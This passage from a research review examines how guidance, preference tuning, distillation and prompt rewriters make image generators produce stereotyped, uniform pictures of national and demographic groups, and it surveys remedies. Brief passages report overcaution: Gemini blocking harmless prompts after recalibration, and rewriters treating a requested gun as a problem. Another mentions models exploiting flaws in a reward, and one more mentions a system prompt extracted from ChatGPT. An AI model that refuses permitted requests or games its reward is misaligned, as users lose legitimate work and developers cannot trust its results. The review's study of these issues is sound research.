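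The closest result comes from *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), which tested models on images labeled by sex, race and medical finding. When the researchers changed a person's sex and raised the guidance scale from 1 to 2.5, a classifier's score for identifying the person's race rose from 75.6 to 90.5, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. When they applied the extra guidance only to sex, the score for race was 71.3. So guidance can make a person's race more obvious even when the goal is to change something else, as one would expect if guidance exaggerates distinctive features. However, these weren't pictures of "a Mexican person", and the classifier's score doesn't measure whether the images became more alike.

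The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run on an open model like FLUX.2. Researchers could generate a few hundred pictures of "a Mexican person" at each of several guidance scales, starting at w = 1, then count the sombreros and measure how much the faces, clothes and settings differ. They would need to count both common and distinctive features and allow for poor image quality at low scales, which could inflate the measured variety.

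Outsiders can't run such a test on Midjourney, because they can't set its denoiser to w = 1. Other models have guidance built in, because developers trained them to copy the pictures a slower model makes with guidance. If the slower model drew 35% women without extra guidance and 20% with it, the copy would learn to draw about 20%. The 15-point gap, which was guidance bias in the slower model, would become model bias in the copy, and changing the guidance scale or the null prompt could no longer remove it.

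## What preference tuning and distillation do to variety

After the main training, many developers tune a model to make pictures that people would rate highly (preference tuning) and distill it into a faster copy. Both steps can make pictures from the same prompt more alike, but not necessarily more stereotyped.

### Maximizing a score

Tuning requires far more ratings than people can give, so developers train a reward model, a network that takes a picture and a prompt and outputs a number predicting how people would rate the picture. The training data for PickScore, for example, came from people who typed prompts into a website and clicked on the picture they preferred. The data for HPS and ImageReward came from people who ranked sets of pictures.

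If R(x, c) is the score of picture x for prompt c, the usual goal is a tuned model p that maximizes

average of R(x, c) − β·D(p ‖ p_original)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's distribution has moved from the original's, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. The best possible solution is

p(x|c) ∝ p_original(x|c)·exp(R(x, c)/β)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives a similar formula for language models and notes that β also controls how sharply the distribution peaks. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the extreme case for language models, in which there is no penalty and all the probability goes to the single highest-scoring output.

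For the imaginary country, 20% of the original model's pictures show robes and the rest show shirts. The table shows the share of pictures with robes after tuning if one kind of picture scores one point higher than the other.

| Penalty weight β | Robes, if robes score higher | Robes, if shirts score higher |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 0.2% |

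With a weak penalty, preference tuning leaves nearly everyone in the pictures dressed alike. This produces a caricature if raters prefer robes, but if they prefer shirts, tuning removes the robes, and the pictures move away from the stereotype while still losing variety.

The formula has the same form as the one for guidance, with exp(R/β) in place of a power of the likelihood ratio. A reward for matching the prompt could therefore favor distinctive features, as guidance does. In Lichtenberg and colleagues' audit of disability, the wheelchair pictures had the highest CLIP scores, so tuning on that score might well produce more wheelchairs.

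### One model before and after tuning

In practice, preference tuning works by trial and error. A common method, Flow-GRPO, generates several pictures from one prompt, scores them, and makes those that score above the set's average more likely and the others less likely. It can't make a type of picture more likely if the model never generates one during tuning.

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, tuned FLUX.1-dev this way with PickScore as the reward. They then made 100 images from each of 85 general-purpose prompts and measured variety with the Vendi score.

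| Version of FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.226 | 5.14 |
| Tuned without the KL penalty | 0.243 | 2.82 |
| Tuned with the KL penalty | 0.233 | 3.64 |

The penalty preserved about a third of the variety that tuning otherwise removed, but it also reduced the gain in PickScore by more than half. *iADD* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff. In its tests, the penalty made models less likely to exploit flaws in the reward, but it may also limit their performance.

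Tuning can also make different people look alike. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how similar faces were across images generated from prompts for a wide range of people. After Flow-GRPO tuning with HPS as the reward, FLUX's similarity score rose from 0.280 to 0.391, and some faces were nearly identical despite prompts describing different people. When the reward also included CLIP's score for matching the prompt, similarity was 0.276, close to the original level, presumably because pictures without the requested features match their prompts badly. Another tuning method, SRPO, made the faces slightly more varied even with HPS alone (0.259).

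Preference tuning often reduces variety, but whether it does depends on the reward. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) attributes the problem to reward models that give higher scores to particular styles, compositions and color schemes. Reward models also score some depictions of people higher than others.

### Which people score higher

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave reward models sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest on average and pictures of Asian people lowest, even with unflattering prompts like "dishonest". For occupations, scores tended to be higher for the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States.

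The researchers then tested how optimizing for these scores changes the pictures. They searched for starting noise that would produce, say, an Asian woman from the prompt "A photo of a doctor", then adjusted the noise to raise the picture's score. Of the people who did not appear White at first, 89% appeared White after optimization with HPS, and 76% did with ImageReward. When the researchers lowered the scores instead, people mostly kept their apparent race, so the change wasn't just a side effect of disturbing the noise. The test shows the direction of the reward's effect, but the researchers never altered the image model itself, and a tuned model might not shift as far.

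Unlike the race test, which used neutral prompts, a second test used prompts that named a group, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". Raising the PickScore led a classifier to flag more of these pictures as sexual. The share rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

The best evidence of how actual tuning affects who appears comes from video. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tuned one video model separately with each of three reward models. Some prompts named an ethnic group, as in "An East Asian person is baking cookies", and others just said "a person". The percentages below are the paper's scores converted back into shares.

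| Version of the video model | Men, when the prompt named an ethnic group | White people, when it named no group |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 90% | 89% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | 96% | 87% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 61% | 93% |
| Tuned with PickScore | 69% | 88% |

HPSv2.0 scored men much higher than women, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore scored women slightly higher. Tuning with each reward model shifted the videos toward the gender it scored higher. For Indian people, tuning with HPSv2.1 cut the share of men from 93% to 57%. Cai and colleagues also trained one reward model to prefer men and another to prefer women. Tuning with the first gave 98% men and tuning with the second gave 65%, which is strong evidence that the ratings caused the shift.

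For race, tuning with either version of HPS barely changed the White share, but it reduced the number of ethnic groups in the videos from four to two. Tuning with PickScore raised the number to five. The paper's measure of White overrepresentation dropped sharply after HPS tuning, but the drop may only reflect the smaller number of groups, because the measure's baseline seems to depend on that number.

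Tuning can therefore strengthen or weaken a skew within a named group. The study didn't measure whether the Indian people in the videos wore turbans, or how much the men differed from each other.

### A preference for attractive faces

People may favor attractive faces when they think they are judging image quality. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces described as AI-generated, although two in each set were photographs of real people. Even between those two, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, including when the instructions asked only about image quality.

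Reward models have the same tendency. When researchers edited 40 facial attributes one at a time, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of five preference models. They then tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a small face generator with PickScore. Both models' faces became younger, more female and, by an automatic measure, more attractive. Attractiveness also varied less, though partly because the scores were close to the measure's maximum.

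A preference for beauty can override the prompt. When PixArt-α was asked for "an unattractive face", the faces it drew had an average attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the researchers adjusted the starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score, the average rose to 0.87.

Tuning a model on a reward that favors young women would work against some stereotypes. It is unlikely to explain why nearly all of Midjourney's Indian men looked over 60.

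#### The beauty-bias study

In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (October 2026), Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues studied faces from 27 image generators. Most prompts named a racial, ethnic or national group, a sex and an occupation, and none mentioned looks. 550 American adults rated the looks of a sample of 1,374 generated and photographed faces on a scale from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10, and all 23 generators with enough rated images scored higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. Generated faces also scored higher than photographs in each of six broad racial and ethnic categories.

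Preference tuning could produce this result, but Alvero and colleagues don't show that it did. They compared finished systems with photographs, and they say they can't separate the effect of tuning from those of training data, filtering or architecture. A model trained on celebrity portraits and stock photos might draw good-looking people without any tuning. Comparing successive versions doesn't show whether tuning is the cause either. From Midjourney 6 to Midjourney 8, the gap between generated and photographed faces shrank on automatic measures but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points in human ratings. The before-and-after evidence comes from Mannering and colleagues and covers only two older models.

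The study also provides little evidence about stereotypes that link a group to a distinctive feature, such as a sombrero. If generated faces are more attractive in every racial category, beauty doesn't distinguish one group from the others. The study didn't measure how much the faces resembled each other, either.

The size of the boost varied by race, at least on automatic measures. On the study's main measure, White faces outscored Black faces by 0.61 standard deviations among generated images and 0.23 among photographs. The other two measures also showed a wider gap among generated faces. This pattern looks more like an exaggerated racial difference, although these measures agree only moderately with human ratings.

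Attractive generated faces can also affect how people judge real ones. In a hiring experiment with 570 adults, some participants saw job candidates with AI-generated faces chosen for their high ratings, while others saw only ordinary photographs. The first group then advanced 72.5% of a set of real candidates to an interview, and the second group advanced 77.4%.

### Why fast models lose variety

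Researchers call the slow model the teacher and its fast copy the student. A popular method, distribution-matching distillation, tries to minimize

D(p_student ‖ p_teacher) = Σ p_student(x)·ln[p_student(x)/p_teacher(x)]

A perfect student would match the teacher exactly and bring this to zero. But a picture that the student never makes adds nothing to the sum, so the penalty for leaving things out is mild. If the teacher draws robes 20% of the time, a student that draws only shirts has a divergence of 0.22. If the teacher draws robes 1% of the time, dropping them costs just 0.01. A student that can't learn everything loses least by giving up the rarest types. (The penalty in preference tuning has the same form, so it is equally lenient about types that vanish.)

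Much of the variety lost in distillation seems to disappear in the distilled model's first step. Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, worked out which final picture a model was heading toward at each step. Distilled versions of SDXL had largely settled the composition after one step, while the original needed about 30% of its steps. When they used the original model for the first step and a distilled one for the rest, the variety returned and, by their measures, exceeded the original's.

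Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, ran a similar test on a four-step copy of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They replaced its first step with the teacher's steps over the same interval and kept the other three. Variety rose for 98 of 100 prompts. They also trained a small correction, called ReSeed, that acts only in the first step and works without the teacher after training. The table shows average variety, measured as 1 minus the mean similarity between ten images from the same prompt.

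| Model | Slow teacher | Four-step student | Student with ReSeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.269 | 0.214 | 0.294 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.283 | 0.236 | 0.328 |

The corrected students were more varied than their teachers, so the correction did more than restore the variety lost in distillation. Predicted human preference fell by at most 2.8%.

These tests didn't count which people appeared or what they wore, so the extra variety could be in poses and backgrounds. Geradts found many near-duplicate faces from fast models, but had no slower versions of those models for comparison.

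Whether distillation strengthens a stereotype probably depends on the teacher. If the teacher puts sombreros on most Mexicans, the student can drop the rare bareheaded ones with little increase in its training loss. Correcting the first step might then bring back different faces, streets and poses, but the student would still be learning from a teacher that draws most Mexicans in sombreros.

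## How prompt rewriters add stereotypes or variety

A rewriter can specify what a person is wearing before the image model runs. If it adds a sombrero to every prompt about a Mexican person, changing the guidance scale won't do much to produce images without one, because the prompt now includes the hat. A rewriter can also add variety that the image model wouldn't produce by itself, and some developers use one for that purpose.

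### Written prompts and internal encodings

With DALL-E 3, a language model rewrites the prompt in ordinary words that programmers can read.

In other systems, a language model takes the place of CLIP as the text encoder. It reads the user's prompt together with a system prompt, and the denoiser receives the language model's internal numbers. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, tested four such models: SANA 1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2. (FLUX.2 can also write out a longer prompt first.)

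SANA 1.5 gives its denoiser the numbers that Gemma 2, a language model from Google, computes while reading the request. The system prompt tells Gemma to write an "Enhanced prompt" with more visual detail, and in one of its examples "A cat sleeping" becomes a fluffy white cat on a sunny windowsill among red flowers. Gemma never writes the enhanced prompt, so any assumptions about the person in the picture are in the numbers, where nobody can simply read them.

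### What a rewrite adds to a group prompt

Alsudais shows how a request for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking a meal in their home was rewritten for DALL-E 3. The new prompt specified traditional Saudi attire, a traditional dish, fond smiles, and a kitchen with geometric patterns and wooden cabinets. Different starting noise can still change the faces and the tiles, but the couple will probably be in traditional clothes every time.

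That rewrite didn't specify the couple's age, but a rewriter can add that too. When Park and colleagues had a language model expand plain job titles, it turned "a home health aide" into a woman in her late 40s and "a credit analyst" into a woman in her late 20s.

DALL-E 3's rewriter used the word "traditional" in 88% of its rewrites about cooking, 32% of those about drinking coffee and 4% of those about soccer. Among pictures that showed traditional attire, 50.3% came from rewrites containing the word, compared with 16.6% of the other pictures. This suggests that the word encourages traditional attire, but it may sometimes describe the food rather than the clothes. In the Saudi example, it described both. And about half of the pictures with traditional attire came from rewrites that didn't use the word.

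Urman and colleagues studied rewriting on a much larger scale. They wrote 280 prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a lawyer" or "a living room", and made 31 more versions of each by adding a country and varying the language, for a total of 8,960 prompts. They analyzed one rewrite per prompt from each of DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. The prompts name a place rather than a nationality, so "a lawyer in Finland" could be a Swede, but a rewriter is likely to treat that prompt and "a Finnish lawyer" similarly.

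They found the ten added words most distinctive of each country, then counted how many of that country's rewrites contained at least one. Between 77% and 96% of rewrites did so for the Swiss and Nordic prompts, which scored worst on their measure of flattening. Rewrites for Finland added snow, pine and birch even when the prompt was about advertising or politics. The words for Mexico included "sombrero", "mariachi", "cactus" and "tacos", and those for Egypt included "pyramid" and "sphinx". One of DALL-E 3's rewrites placed an Australian opposition politician in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in the foreground.

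Rewriters also give rich Western countries this treatment, although the United States was among the least affected. The United States also scored lowest with all three systems on a separate measure of how much adding a country changed the rewrite. Some of that may be due to language, since the American prompts were already in English, unlike most of the others.

To test whether the added words affected the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave both original and rewritten prompts to SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, two image models that don't rewrite prompts themselves. GPT-5.4-nano, a small language model, wrote the rewrites, and another model described the pictures. For each image model, 13 to 15 distinctive words were significantly more common in descriptions of the pictures from rewritten prompts, and only one or two were less common. Kangaroos and the outback were distinctive of Australia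 only after rewriting. Since the image model stayed the same, the rewriter must have caused the difference.

India was a partial exception. Both kinds of prompt produced markers such as bindis and dhotis, and the rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. This part of the study covered only English prompts about four countries, which did not include Mexico. National stereotypes don't require a rewriter, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced many without one.

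### Why repeated rewrites may choose the same details

A rewriter that adds details doesn't have to reduce variety, because it could add different details each time. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) gives a formula that separates the two effects:

H(X|c) = Σ p(c′|c)·H(X|c′) + I(X; C′|c)

Here c is the user's prompt, c′ is one possible rewrite, C′ is the rewrite chosen at random, and X is the picture. H is entropy, a measure of variety that is 0 if all the pictures are of the same type. The first term is the average variety among pictures made from a single rewrite. The second, called mutual information, measures how much the choice of rewrite changes the picture. Longer prompts usually lower the first term because they leave fewer details open, so to keep the pictures varied, the rewriter has to raise the second by varying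 what it writes.

The table applies this to clothing in the imaginary country, where 20% of people wear robes. It assumes that the image model draws whatever clothes the rewrite specifies, and that if the rewrite mentions none, the model draws each kind of clothing as often as people there wear it.

| What the rewriter writes | Variety within a rewrite (bits) | Variety between rewrites (bits) | Total | Pictures with robes |
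|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about clothes | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | 20% |
| Always "a robe" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| "A robe" 90% of the time, otherwise "a shirt" | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 90% |
| "A robe" half the time, otherwise "a shirt" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The last rewriter produces the most variety, but it also exaggerates how many people wear robes. A rewriter that mentions clothes would have to write "a robe" exactly a fifth of the time to avoid changing how the country is portrayed, and there is no particular reason to expect a language model to do that.

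Repeated rewrites of the same prompt will probably resemble each other. The only specific information in "a Mexican person" is the word "Mexican", so a language model that has to add vivid detail will probably add things associated with Mexico. GPT-4's written imitations of people also tended toward caricature. A language model writes one word at a time, and each word affects the next, so related details tend to appear together. After "traditional", for example, it is more likely to write "embroidered" than "denim".

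Developers also often make a language model's output less random than its probabilities imply. Suppose a rewriter gives "robe" a 60% probability and "shirt" 40%. The usual control for randomness is temperature. Setting it to 0.5 squares the odds, which raises the share of robes to 69%, and at 0 the model always writes "robe". Preference tuning can similarly make a language model choose its likeliest words more often.

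No published study seems to have measured how much repeated rewrites of the same group prompt differ. Urman and colleagues analyzed one rewrite per prompt, so they measured repetition across topics. But if snow turns up in rewrites about Finnish politics and Finnish advertising, it probably also turns up in most rewrites of "a Finnish person".

There is some evidence about rewriting in general. *WeGen* (2025) uses randomly sampled rewrites because existing methods produced nearly identical images from one prompt, even with different starting noise. But *DiverseVAR* (2025) found that rewriting added much less variety than changing how the image model samples. When a prompt was already detailed, the rewrites often changed only the wording. *POET* (2025) generates a first batch of images, finds what they have in common, and rewrites the prompt to vary only that.

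### Do language-model encoders increase skew?

Park and colleagues asked whether models that use a language model as their encoder are more biased than models that don't. (They are a different team from the one that changed the person without changing the house.) They started with 256 occupations and wrote four prompts for each, 1,024 in total:

- the occupation alone, such as "a botanist"
- the occupation with one group named, such as "young botanist"
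- the same with an activity, such as talking with friends
- a long description of the occupation that a language model had written.

Eight image models each made ten pictures per prompt. Another AI model labeled the apparent gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people in them, and the researchers scored how far each set of pictures was from an equal split on each attribute. They left out any attribute that the prompt specified, so pictures of "a female civil engineer" counted toward the scores for age and ethnicity but not gender.

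On average, the four models with language-model encoders were more skewed than the four without, at every level of detail. But the gap was small, and the ranking of individual models depended on which AI model did the labeling. The table shows scores from two alternative labelers for six of the models. A score of 0 means equal shares, and 1 means the largest possible skew.

| Image model | Language-model encoder | Skew, labeled by InternVL3 | Skew, labeled by GPT-4o |
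|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | No | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | No | 0.806 | 0.748 |
| FLUX.1-dev | No | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | No | 0.842 | 0.886 |
| SANA 1.5 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.859 |
| Qwen-Image | Yes | 0.867 | 0.897 |

When GPT-4o did the labeling, FLUX.1 Kontext, which has no language-model encoder, was more skewed than SANA. The two families also differ in training data, size and later tuning, so the comparison can't show that the encoder is responsible. Showing that would require training the same image model twice with different encoders.

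Naming one group in a prompt increased the skew in other attributes. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. This also happens in models without language-model encoders. With InternVL3 as the labeler, the average skew rose by 0.048 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, compared with only 0.015 in Qwen-Image.

### Removing the system prompt

To look for a cause, Park and colleagues removed the system prompt and kept everything else the same. They measured whether the encoding of a job title was closer to male words, such as "man" and "his", or to female ones, and found weaker gender associations without the system prompt. They also had the language model write out its interpretation of neutral prompts, and it used fewer gendered words when the system prompt was missing.

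The written interpretations matched the demographic attributes of the people in the pictures 64% of the time, but some agreement would happen by chance. If the text and the pictures each showed men 70% of the time, with no connection between them, they would agree on gender in 58% of cases. The image models never receive this text. The researchers use it only as a clue to what the encoding contains.

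The best evidence therefore comes from the pictures. The table shows their average skew and, for prompts that name one group, how similar the pictures were to each other. Lower is better for both.

| Measure | Model | Usual system prompt | No system prompt | FairPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average skew | Qwen-Image | 0.902 | 0.890 | 0.844 |
| Average skew | SANA 1.5 | 0.876 | 0.867 | 0.790 |
| Similarity, one group named | Qwen-Image | 0.903 | 0.895 | 0.884 |
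| Similarity, one group named | SANA 1.5 | 0.880 | 0.853 | 0.784 |

Removing the system prompt barely reduced the skew, and in SANA the gender skew rose slightly, from 0.906 to 0.916. So the system prompt affects the encoding, but most of the skew in these two models must come from somewhere else. Unusually, the similarity figures measure variety among pictures from prompts that name a group, though the groups are broad, such as "young" or "Asian", and each prompt also names a job.

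The long descriptions raised the similarity between pictures in Qwen-Image from 0.895 for the bare job title to 0.934, but hardly changed it in SANA. All ten pictures came from the same description, so the scores measure only the variety within a single rewrite.

#### FairPro

Park and colleagues propose a remedy called FairPro, which replaces the fixed system prompt with one written for each request. The language model identifies stereotypes that the user's prompt might trigger, then writes an instruction meant to avoid them. The encoder processes this instruction together with the user's prompt. Anything the user specified should stay the same, so if the prompt asks for a male art teacher without giving his ethnicity, he should remain male but his ethnicity can vary.

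This worked better than deleting the system prompt. The gender skew fell from 0.925 to 0.816 in Qwen-Image and from 0.906 to 0.771 in SANA, but the age skew changed very little. The pictures also became more varied, though in SANA some of the extra variety may come from pictures that fit the prompt less well, since the score for how well pictures match bare job titles fell from 0.275 to 0.262. Generation took 5% longer in Qwen-Image and 23% longer in SANA.

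A general instruction to be fair, written without seeing the user's prompt, made both models slightly more skewed. Rewriting the user's prompt while keeping the usual system prompt made little difference. In one example, the rewrite changed "a doctor" to a healthcare professional in diverse settings, which varies the setting but not the person shown.

FairPro's results are still far from equal shares, and equal shares aren't always the right target. A lower score also doesn't show that the Asian botanists in the pictures stopped resembling a stereotype of Asian people, because the study didn't count stereotypical features.

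### Telling a rewriter to diversify

For DALL-E 2, OpenAI introduced a technique to make the people in pictures more diverse when a prompt, like "firefighter", didn't specify race or gender. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users were then 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the people in DALL-E 3's test pictures were mostly white, young and female, so the company tuned ChatGPT's prompt rewriting to describe people more diversely.

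The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* published a system prompt that users had extracted from ChatGPT. It told ChatGPT to write four captions by default and make them as diverse as possible. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the text, but users got the same text from different accounts. Asking for four captions at once is sensible because the language model can make each caption different from the ones it has already written, which it can't do if it handles each picture separately.

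The same rewriter can add both variety and stereotypes. Urman and colleagues quote DALL-E 3's rewrite of "a family", which has an East Asian mother, a white father, a Black daughter, a South Asian son and a Middle Eastern toddler. The same system added a koala when the prompt asked for an Australian politician. An instruction to vary people's ethnicity evidently doesn't stop a rewriter from adding national clichés when the prompt names a country.

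Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, tested prompt rewriting with four language models and three open image models. Each language model analyzed which biases a prompt might trigger and then wrote new prompts for a set of four images. For prompts about jobs, the share of women in Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures rose from 39% to between 44% and 49%, depending on the language model. The share of people who weren't white rose from 25% to between 48% and 57%.

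Some of the test prompts named a country or a continent. Without rewriting, SDXL's four pictures of an African house looked almost the same, while the rewritten prompts produced a broader range of African styles. But ChatGPT's rewrite of "an Ethiopian car" led to cars painted in the colors of the Ethiopian flag, which may well add variety but is also close to a caricature. These are only examples, since each prompt had four pictures and they were judged by eye.

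Some rewriters also turned "a photo of X" into a photo of a diverse group of X, which puts all the variety into one picture and ignores the request for a single person. The rewriters also interfered with long prompts from people who knew exactly what they wanted. For example, one prompt asked for a soldier holding a gun, and the rewriters treated the gun as a problem.

The word "diverse" is especially unhelpful for a picture of one person, since one person can't be diverse. If an image model renders the word the same way every time, the pictures will all shift in the same direction. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, saw this happen after adding explicit diversity instructions to prompts about five occupations. SDXL Turbo's nurses went from all White to all Black, and Imagen 4's CEOs went from all White to 89% Asian and 11% Black. These figures come from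 only ten pictures each.

A rewriter can avoid this by assigning specific attributes in chosen proportions. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system in which the user picks a reference population, such as the United States or the world. For "a doctor", the language model looks up each racial group's share of doctors and writes separate prompts for White, Black and Asian doctors to match. It should return no figures for a prompt like "a happy person", which has no known statistics. It would probably also return none for most of the attributes that matter within a group, such as what people in Mexico wear to cook dinner, because there are no official statistics on them.

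### Too little diversity and too much

In February 2024, Google temporarily suspended image generation in Gemini, its AI assistant, after the system produced racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, diverse Vikings and female popes. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) attributes the pictures to efforts to promote demographic diversity, and reports that attempts to recalibrate the system then led it to block harmless prompts. It cites a post in which Google admitted that Gemini "got it wrong". The paper doesn't identify which part of the system added the diversity, so the episode isn't clear evidence about prompt rewriters. But a rewriter that inserts an ethnicity without considering the rest of the prompt would make the same mistake.

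Friedrich and colleagues built a test called DivBench to measure both kinds of error. It has 60 prompts. Twenty, such as "CEO" and "farmer", leave gender and race open. The other forty imply one of them, as "pope" implies a man and "Maasai person" implies someone African. The test uses two scores:

precision = correct groups shown / all groups shown

recall = correct groups shown / all groups that would be correct

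A model that draws only male CEOs has a recall of 50% for gender, because it shows only one of the two correct genders. A model that draws both male and female popes has a precision of 50%, because only one of the two genders it shows is correct.

Most of the nine models had high precision and much lower recall, meaning they rarely added diversity where it didn't belong but often omitted it where it belonged. Adobe's Firefly was the exception, with the highest recall but also the most inappropriate diversity.

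The researchers then tried to improve Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering pictures toward a random gender and race, regardless of the prompt, produced mistakes like Gemini's. A rewriter did best on both scores. It asked a language model which genders and races would fit the prompt, took a majority vote over several answers, and added the result to the prompt. Peinl's rewriters also got most historical prompts right with little help, although Mistral changed three of four kings of England to women.

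DivBench checks attributes such as the gender and ethnicity of the people in images, but not their clothes or settings. A model could draw a hundred nearly identical Maasai people in red robes and still have perfect precision for race. A rewriter tuned to do well on this test would learn when to vary gender and ethnicity, but would learn nothing about varying clothes or settings.

### What users prefer

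Users may not like a prompt rewriter even if it removes stereotypes. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) gave 100 short prompts, including 34 that named a nationality, to DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core. GPT-4o checked the images for stereotypes, then rewrote the prompts to avoid them.

For nationalities, the checklist had 12 questions about things like clothing, food and skin tone. The average picture showed a stereotype on 36% of them before GPT-4o rewrote the prompt and 14% afterward. GPT-4o also scored the pictures, which could make the improvement look larger than it was, though human reviewers agreed with about 88% of its judgments in a sample.

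Reducing stereotypes didn't necessarily increase variety. The new prompt for "a Bangladeshi person" described someone confident and smartly dressed in an urban environment. This avoids the markets and villages of the original pictures, but it also fixes the clothes and the setting, so every picture could show a smartly dressed person in a city. The researchers noticed that the new pictures often looked more generic and less specific to the country.

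They also interviewed 17 people in the United States, who first described what they expected to see and then compared pictures from the original and rewritten prompts. In 153 comparisons, participants preferred the rewritten version 72 times and the original 66 times, with no clear preference in the other 15. Many said they valued diversity, yet stereotyped pictures often matched their expectations better. One expected a picture of a French person to include narrow streets, a small café and perhaps the Eiffel Tower.

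The sample was small, and participants were often judging countries they knew little about. One based her idea of Bangladeshis on Indian friends. People from those countries might choose differently, but a developer who collects ratings from the general public will mostly get them from outsiders. If the outsiders' choices are as evenly split as these, a reward model trained on them would barely penalize the stereotype.

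## Which remedies restore variety within a group

A model can draw every group in equal numbers and still caricature each one, for example by putting every South Asian woman in the same sari. Mucher and colleagues found that darker-skinned faces were more alike than lighter ones in all three of their models, so drawing more people with dark skin wouldn't necessarily make those people more varied. (The network that compared the faces may explain part of the difference.)

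Balancing the totals across pictures can make the people within each picture more alike. Many methods apply one correction to the whole picture, so a request for a team of firefighters might produce all men half the time and all women the other half. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) report in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* that one such method left the people within each picture less varied than no correction did. Their method finds each person in the denoiser's attention maps and steers each one separately. They tested it on prompts that name occupations, not social groups.

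Choi and colleagues tested a remedy on prompts that name a group, although the pictures showed objects. They added "avoiding stereotypical styles" to prompts such as "car for women". The table shows how this changed the differences between groups and the uniformity within each group, which they calculated from the entropy of attributes like color.

| Model | Difference between groups | Uniformity within a group |
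|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Pro | −34.7% | −5.5% |
| GPT Image-1 | −32.8% | +9.9% |
| Qwen-Image | −24.6% | +19.3% |

GPT Image-1 came to produce nearly the same car for men and women. The changes in uniformity weren't statistically significant overall, and this test covered only cars and sofas. But a developer who measured only the gap between groups would have counted all three models as successes.

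Remedies are also evidence about causes. For example, StayFair changes only the null prompt, so any skew it removes must depend on guidance. A remedy that adds something new is weaker evidence. Asking for "an Indian woman" produces women whichever part of the system left them out, so it doesn't show which part did.

### Tuning a model toward chosen shares

An early approach retrained the denoiser until its pictures matched a target. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023) describes a training loss with three parts. The first penalizes group shares that differ from the target, the second penalizes pictures that look different from the original model's, and the third keeps each face close to the most similar face in a set of real photographs. The second part protects image quality, but it also makes the tuned model less likely to vary clothes, poses and settings that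 the original always draws the same way.

A newer method, MultiMaxPO, scores sets of pictures instead of single ones. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, the reward for a set of k pictures is

G = Σ_d max_i r_d(xᵢ)

Here r_d(xᵢ) is how clearly picture i shows category d. Only the best example of each category counts, so a second White man adds little and the first Indian woman adds a lot. If each picture belongs to exactly one category, and category d has a share q_d of the model's output, the average reward is

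Σ_d [1 − (1 − q_d)^k]

With k = 1 this is always 1, whatever the shares are. With larger sets, it is highest when all the shares are equal.

An equal split would be a mistake for clothing in the imaginary country, where 20% of people wear robes. With k = 2, the average reward is 1.32 if the model draws 20% robes and 1.5 if it draws 50%, so training would push the model toward a caricature. Giving shirts four times the weight of robes would make 20% the best result again, but this requires knowing the right share first. The researchers used equal weights and say that an equal target doesn't suit prompts whose context implies a particular group.

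MultiMaxPO made Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's pictures more racially varied in a test on 200 occupations not seen in training, with 16 pictures for each. An independent classifier was used to score variety on a scale where 1 means equal shares of five racial categories, and the score rose from 0.494 to 0.771. Predicted human preference and the match to the prompt didn't fall. Weak guidance, which adds a random group word to the prompt's encoding, scored 0.738, but the match to the prompt fell by about 30%. On FLUX.1-dev, MultiMaxPO raised the score from 0.387 to only 0.581.

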